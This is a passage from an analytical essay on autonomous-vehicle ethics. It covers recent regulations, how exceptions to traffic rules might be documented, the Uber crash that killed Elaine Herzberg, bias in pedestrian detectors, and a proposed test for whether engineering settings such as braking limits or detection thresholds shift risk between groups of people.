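Official texts give only partial answers. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan note in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* that, under the German ethics code of 2017, authorities should not license automated systems unless the systems are expected to at least reduce harm. The European Commission's expert group published its report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues), in 2020. According to Reed and colleagues, the report requires that automated vehicles at least not increase physical harm compared with conventional driving. It also calls for careful thought about when they might break traffic rules.

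The international standard ISO 39003, *Road traffic safety (RTS)* (2023), covers exceptions, discretionary rules, violations and deviations. It gives designers points to consider but does not prescribe outcomes. It applies only to level 5 vehicles, which can drive themselves wherever a human could, so robotaxis that work only in certain areas fall outside its formal scope.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 counts a vehicle as driving legally if it has an "acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". This accepts that some violations will happen, but does not permit the manufacturer to plan them. Ministers must prepare a statement of safety principles that aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

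The United Nations adopted its first global rules for fully autonomous driving on 24 June 2026. They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules create common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles, UN News reports in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft used a safety case instead of a single performance figure. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough.

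| Text | Status in December 2026 | Main decision left to others |
|---|---|---|
| German ethics code | Advisory | Which rules a car may break to reduce harm |
| European expert report | Advisory | When non-compliance is justified |
| ISO 39003:2023 | Voluntary guidance | What the car should do in each case |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Law since May 2024; in 2025 the government planned full implementation for the second half of 2027 | How low the risk of an infraction must be |
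| UN rules | Adopted, but not yet in effect | How a manufacturer shows that its vehicle is safe enough |

The UN rules come in two versions, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. According to a United Nations (2026) notice, Regulation No. 185 will bind all parties to its agreement except those that give notice that they disagree or do not intend to apply it. Work on amendments has begun, and GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists January 2029 as the deadline for final proposals.

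Draft guidance for the UN rules says that automated vehicles need ways to detect and respond to instructions from road-safety agents, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK proposed in April 2026 to clarify a requirement about disrupting traffic so that it would allow normal interactions, such as joining from a ramp or waiting to turn. It's less clear whether following a cyclist for 20 minutes would count as a normal interaction.

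Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving sets out a more specific procedure. A car that could continue only by breaking traffic law must put itself in a minimal-risk condition, usually by stopping safely. It then proposes manoeuvres to a human technical supervisor, who decides whether to approve one. This could help a car stuck behind a double-parked van, but it would not apply to the car behind the cyclist, which can lawfully continue, though more slowly.

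### Putting an exception in writing

Any exception should have a written record of when it may be used, its limits, who approved it and the evidence for it. The table compares what Tesla disclosed about the rolling stop with a possible record for passing the cyclist. The cyclist entries are illustrative and assume that both the autonomous vehicle and any oncoming car travel at 50 km/h.

| Entry | Tesla's rolling stop | Passing the cyclist |
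|---|---|---|
| Condition | All-way stop, sufficient visibility, no relevant road users detected, function enabled | Cyclist at 25 km/h or less, a queue behind, and at least 150 metres of clear road detected |
| Limit | 5.6 mph, on roads with limits of 30 mph or less | At most 5 seconds over the line, at least 1.5 metres from the cyclist, and never above the speed limit |
| Approver | Nobody outside Tesla named | The legislature, or a road authority with the legal power to grant exceptions |
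| Evidence | No known crashes | Measured risks of passing and of staying behind, including detection errors |

The 150 metres consists of the 120 metres that the manoeuvre needs and a 30-metre margin. The record should also specify what the car does if an oncoming vehicle appears after the car has pulled out, since dropping back may be safer than finishing the pass.

Tesla's lack of known crashes is weak evidence, because a rare danger may take a long time to appear. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one pass in 100,000 leads to a dangerous encounter, a company would need about 300,000 passes without one. A fleet making 1,000 passes a day would take about 300 days. The approver could start with simulations and track tests, then allow a small number of cars to use the exception until a fixed date.

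Each time they pass a cyclist, the cars should log the detected clear distance, the gap to the cyclist, the time over the line and whether there was a queue. If the log showed cars crossing without a queue, or with only 90 metres of clear road, the approver would need the power to have the exception disabled across the fleet. Tesla's wireless update shows that this is technically possible.

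## Judging whether moral and operational choices can be kept apart

A legislature could let cars cross a double line to pass a cyclist, and specify the speed, the gap and the length of clear road. The car would still depend on many settings that the legislature never considered, such as how hard it may brake and how certain the software must be before it treats a shape as a person. Whether this matters depends on whether engineers can choose those settings without also making moral choices. The argument that they can runs roughly as follows:

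1. People can write down moral priorities, such as putting the cyclist's safety before the passenger's time, without mentioning the details of planning or control.
2. The planning and control software can carry out these priorities faithfully.
3. The part of the software that applies the priorities receives all the information that matters morally.
4. Different people can therefore design, test and own the moral and engineering parts separately.

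The conclusion is attractive. Lawmakers could settle the priorities without learning control theory, and engineers could improve the braking without reopening a public debate.

### Turning a priority into numbers

The rule "Put the cyclist's safety before the passenger's time" doesn't mention steering or sensors, but it doesn't determine a manoeuvre. Fisher and colleagues noted in 2020 that it was not yet possible to go from written standards to formal specifications that software tools can check. A person, often an engineer, has to interpret the rule and turn it into numbers.

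Some numbers that look like technical constants are trade-offs between people. In Suryana and colleagues' scoring method, the constant 0.2 made a metre over the line count as much as a second of waiting. *Optimizing Passenger Comfort in Cost Functions for Trajectory Planning* (2018) starts from five empirically found planner weights between 0.01 and 0.7. Finding weights this way is normal engineering practice, but weights that give a smooth ride may also determine how much room the car leaves other people.

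Other numbers are estimates of fact, and they affect risk too. Suppose a legislature limits the chance of hitting a cyclist to one in a million per pass. The engineers assume that cyclists' sideways movements follow a normal distribution, and count any movement larger than the gap as a collision. The car then has to leave about 0.95 metres if the standard deviation is 0.2 metres, and about 1.43 metres if it is 0.3 metres. Measurements can help, but if they leave both values plausible, somebody has to risk either passing too closely or waiting for no reason. Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk. When the evidence is incomplete, deciding what to accept as fact depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

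A defender of separation could reply that the priorities only need to be more precise. For example, one priority could be that the car should accept up to ten seconds of delay to prevent a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury. This rule mentions only outcomes, so it would apply to any planner. I think this reply succeeds in principle, but such priorities would be hard to write. The example implies that preventing one serious injury is worth ten million seconds of passengers' time, or about 116 days, and few legislatures would want to publish such a figure. Engineers would also have to measure how each setting affects delay and injuries.

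### Options that the control software removes

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the software did all the driving on a mapped route while a human operator supervised. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but did not recognise that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before. By then the car could not avoid her within its braking limits, and the system was designed not to use emergency braking when it could only make a crash less severe. The system relied on the operator, who had been streaming a television show and looked up about a second before the impact.

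The automatic braking also had a one-second delay in emergencies, Smart Cities Dive reports. Uber's engineers added the delay, called "action suppression", to avoid unnecessary extreme manoeuvres, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Their concern was reasonable, since braking hard for a false alarm can injure passengers or cause a rear-end collision. But the delay shifted risk from those people to whoever was in front of the car.

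The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. By a rough calculation, it would have hit her at about 26 mph if it had taken half a second to respond and then braked at 7 metres per second squared. With a further one-second delay, the 1.2 seconds would have run out before the car began to slow.

A moral component that ranked pedestrians above everything else could not have helped in those 1.2 seconds, because hard braking was not among its options. The people who set the priorities could reasonably require the control software to make full braking available at all times, but they would then be specifying control details, which separation is supposed to make unnecessary.

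Limited computing time can remove options too. Suppose a planner considers gaps of 1, 1.5 and 2 metres when passing a cyclist, and a parked car on the far side limits the gap to 1.9 metres. The planner picks 1.5 metres. If engineers have to drop every second candidate because the processor is slower, only 1 and 2 metres remain. The car then either passes with a gap of 1 metre or waits, even though its priorities haven't changed.

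### People whom perception leaves out

Uber's software first classified Herzberg as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist. According to IEEE Spectrum, each time the classification changed, the software treated her as a new object and lost her previous path, and it assumed that unknown objects were stationary. A rule that protected pedestrians would not have applied under any of these classifications.

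Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (116 metres) away, and brick paving on the median looked like a path, so it was foreseeable that somebody would cross there despite signs telling pedestrians not to. In effect, the design assumed that people would cross only where they were supposed to. Uber made extensive changes to the system after the crash.

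Detection errors can also affect some groups more than others. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images and calculated the share of people in each group that the detectors missed.

| Comparison | First group missed | Second group missed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children and adults | 43.9% | 23.8% | 20.1 points |
| Women and men | 21.5% | 20.3% | 1.2 points |
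| Women and men at night | 36.6% | 33.2% | 3.4 points |
| Light-skinned and dark-skinned people | 30.1% | 29.7% | 0.4 points |

Only two of the four differences were statistically significant, the one for age and the one between women and men at night. The images included only 591 children, but that gives a margin of error of about 4 points for a single detector, far less than the 20-point difference.

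Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because children look smaller in the images. A 1.1-metre child has to be at 65% of the distance of a 1.7-metre adult to look as tall. If poor visibility prevents a detector from finding adults more than 30 metres away, it might find the child only within 19 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs 20.7 metres to stop, so it could stop for the adult but not for the child.

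These detectors are research models that work on single camera images, whereas a real car combines many images and often also uses radar or lidar. If each image were an independent chance to detect someone, the average detector would miss an adult in all ten of ten successive images about once in 1.75 million cases, and a child about once in 3,800. Real images are not independent, because a child who looks small in one will look small in the next. Extra images therefore help everyone, but they don't necessarily remove the difference between groups.

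The evidence on skin tone is more disputed. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) tested eight models in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*. On a strict measure, which requires the detector to place its box around the person accurately, average precision was 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. On a looser measure, the scores were 92.0% and 91.4%. The test images included only 100 darker-skinned people, and Wilson and colleagues warn that their estimate for this group is accurate only to within 17 percentage points.

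Li and colleagues used the same driving dataset and a loose standard for box placement, so their small overall difference is compatible with the earlier result. The three of their eight detectors that showed a significant difference missed light-skinned people more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 points. In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), the direction of the difference also depends on the lighting and the measure. The evidence for worse detection of children is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a consistent skin-tone bias.

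Developers influence such differences when they train a detector. Wilson and colleagues' training data had about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned as darker-skinned people, so standard training gave lighter-skinned people more influence. When they tripled the weight of darker-skinned people, the strict score rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker-skinned people and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people. These gains are uncertain because there were so few test cases, but they suggest that detection can improve for one group without getting worse for another.

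Telling the planner where the detector might have missed someone would help more than giving children more weight, which would not protect a child the detector has missed. In *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk*, Thornton (2018) argues that when a large vehicle blocks the view of a crosswalk, an approaching car's speed should depend on how uncertain the scene is. An ethical component could also take uncertainty into account if the perception software passed it on along with its detections.

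### Replies in favour of separation

Separate software can still be useful despite these objections, because one component can set a limit that several others apply, even when moral and practical reasons overlap. Suryana and colleagues recommend distinguishing the justification for a behaviour from the level that carries it out. For example, developers could define the minimum gap to a cyclist once and have the planner, the controller and the safety checker all use it, so that an auditor would have only one number to check.

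Explicit limits are also easier to audit. An auditor might not think to check whether the permitted length of an explanation affects overtaking, as it did in CARE-Drive. But if a separate component rejects every pass with a gap under 1.5 metres, the auditor can at least confirm that it applies this limit to the distances it receives.

Separation can also help assign responsibility. If Uber had recorded who approved the braking delay, why, and whose risk it increased, investigators could have traced the decision to particular people. But separation can blur responsibility too. An ethics board might take the blame for priorities that another team's settings had overridden, while that team could say it had made only technical decisions.

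### Does ordinary driving involve moral choices?

Evans and colleagues agree that responsibility belongs to people, because they don't consider vehicles moral agents. A computer processes symbols without understanding them, so an image labelled "cat" teaches it nothing about real cats. But its behaviour can still matter morally. They imagine an autonomous coffee machine that serves young men but never old women. The machine has no concept of age or gender, but its behaviour is discriminatory, and its designers should have prevented it.

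Evans and colleagues distinguish two kinds of machine ethics. Structural ethics concerns the system's design and the people behind it, and includes principles such as transparency, accountability and privacy. Tactical ethics concerns the machine's decisions when people's claims conflict. They hold that structural ethics is enough in normal driving, because the car makes no "critical discriminatory decisions" and can satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once. Tactical ethics becomes necessary when, for example, a collision is unavoidable or a risky manoeuvre sets the passengers' safety against someone else's.

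Himmelreich and the philosopher Patrick Lin hold that ordinary driving also distributes risk. The disagreement depends on what it means to satisfy a claim to safety. If it means that nobody gets hurt on a given trip, a car can almost always satisfy everyone's claim. If it means keeping each person's risk low, claims conflict whenever the car passes a cyclist, because leaving more room may take the car closer to oncoming traffic or force it to wait. The second meaning is more useful to a manufacturer because its cars may make the same choice a million times a day.

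Evans and colleagues' design also points towards the second meaning, since it weights road users differently even in normal driving. They suggest that a car may need to follow cyclists at longer distances, and somebody has to decide how much delay is acceptable for the extra distance. They recommend fitting the ethical parameters first and then adjusting the others together with them, so that the others don't cancel out the ethical ones. This is good advice, but it would be unnecessary if engineers could tune the two sets independently.

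Denying that cars are moral agents therefore doesn't show that moral and engineering choices are separate. A detector that misses children more often than adults resembles the coffee machine, since it treats groups differently without any concept of them. The people responsible include those who chose its training data and decided the detector was good enough to use.

### Which kinds of separation work

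It is still useful to label considerations as moral, strategic, tactical or operational, because the labels do not imply anything about how the software works. Labelling does harm only if a setting escapes moral review because of its label. Uber's braking delay, for example, could escape review because it looks operational.

A separate ethical component is worthwhile for enforcing explicit limits, such as a minimum gap. It can't contain all the moral choices, because other components determine which people appear in its input and which manoeuvres are available to it.

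Dividing decisions between institutions works only if the institutions agree on outcomes as well as principles. A legislature that says "safety first" but lets the manufacturer set every number also lets the manufacturer make much of the moral decision. The legislature would keep more control if it set limits on risk and required the manufacturer to report how its settings affect different groups. The manufacturer could still choose the settings, but a regulator could reject them.

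Testing the parts separately can find faults in each but miss unfairness in the whole car. Suppose a planner leaves 1.5 metres for every pedestrian in its input, and the detector performs like the average in Li and colleagues' study. The planning team can truthfully report that the planner treats everyone equally. The perception team can report that the detector finds 76% of pedestrians in single images, a figure that children barely affect because they make up only 3% of the people in the data. Neither report would show that the detector finds only 56% of the children.

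### The one-setting test

An assessor can use a short test to find out whether an engineering setting also involves a moral choice:

1. Write down the car's stated priorities and keep them fixed.
2. Change one engineering setting within the range that engineers consider reasonable.
3. Run the same scenarios with the old and new values, and compare the risk to each group of people.
4. If the change shifts risk from one group to another, refer the setting to whoever is responsible for the moral priorities.

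Suppose a car's stated priority is the cyclist's safety, and a comfort setting limits how hard it brakes in ordinary driving. The car comes round a bend at 50 km/h, detects a cyclist 20 metres ahead travelling at 25 km/h, and responds after half a second. With a limit of 4 metres per second squared, it matches the cyclist's speed 10.5 metres behind. With a limit of 2, the passenger gets a smoother ride, but the car ends up only 4.5 metres behind. At 25 km/h the car needs about 7 metres to stop, so if the cyclist fell at that moment, it could stop in time only if it had used the higher limit. The lower limit shifts risk to the cyclist even though the stated priority hasn't changed.

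*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) gives real figures for another setting, the confidence threshold. A detector gives each possible person a score from 0 to 1, and the software ignores anything below the threshold. A higher threshold generally means fewer false alarms, and so less needless braking, but more missed people. The table shows its results for a detector called CSP.

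| Confidence threshold | Pedestrians missed | Extra misses for side-on compared with back-facing pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.6% | 5.8 points |
| 0.25 | 25.1% | 10.1 points |
| 0.50 | 35.8% | 12.0 points |
| 0.75 | 52.2% | 13.6 points |

Pedestrians who appear side-on are often crossing the road, so missing them is particularly dangerous. The miss rate for each group can be estimated from the share of pedestrians facing each way. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 increases the estimated rate from about 16% to 60% for side-on pedestrians and from about 10% to 47% for those facing away, so the side-on group bears more of the added risk. An assessor should compare these rates rather than only their ratio, which falls from 1.6 to 1.3 and would make the higher threshold seem fairer.

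Better engineering can make such a choice matter less. With the most accurate detector that Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested, the same change in threshold raised the overall miss rate only from 1.2% to 10.8%, and the difference between the two groups from 0.4 to 4.1 percentage points.

A shift in risk doesn't prove that a setting is wrong. A higher threshold might prevent enough rear-end collisions to justify some missed detections, but an engineer should not decide that alone. A setting that raises everyone's risk equally can pass the test and still be dangerous, so ordinary safety testing has to catch it.

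Changing one setting at a time can miss combined effects. *Optimizing Passenger Comfort in Cost Functions for Trajectory Planning* varied each planner weight separately, with the others at their defaults, and found that no single weight dominated the cost of curved paths. Backup systems can hide a setting's effect completely. Suppose a car brakes if either its camera or its radar detects a pedestrian. Making one sensor less sensitive might change nothing, because the other still detects everyone, but making both less sensitive could leave some pedestrians undetected. A car with 100 settings has 4,950 pairs of settings, so an assessor should start with pairs that protect against the same failure.
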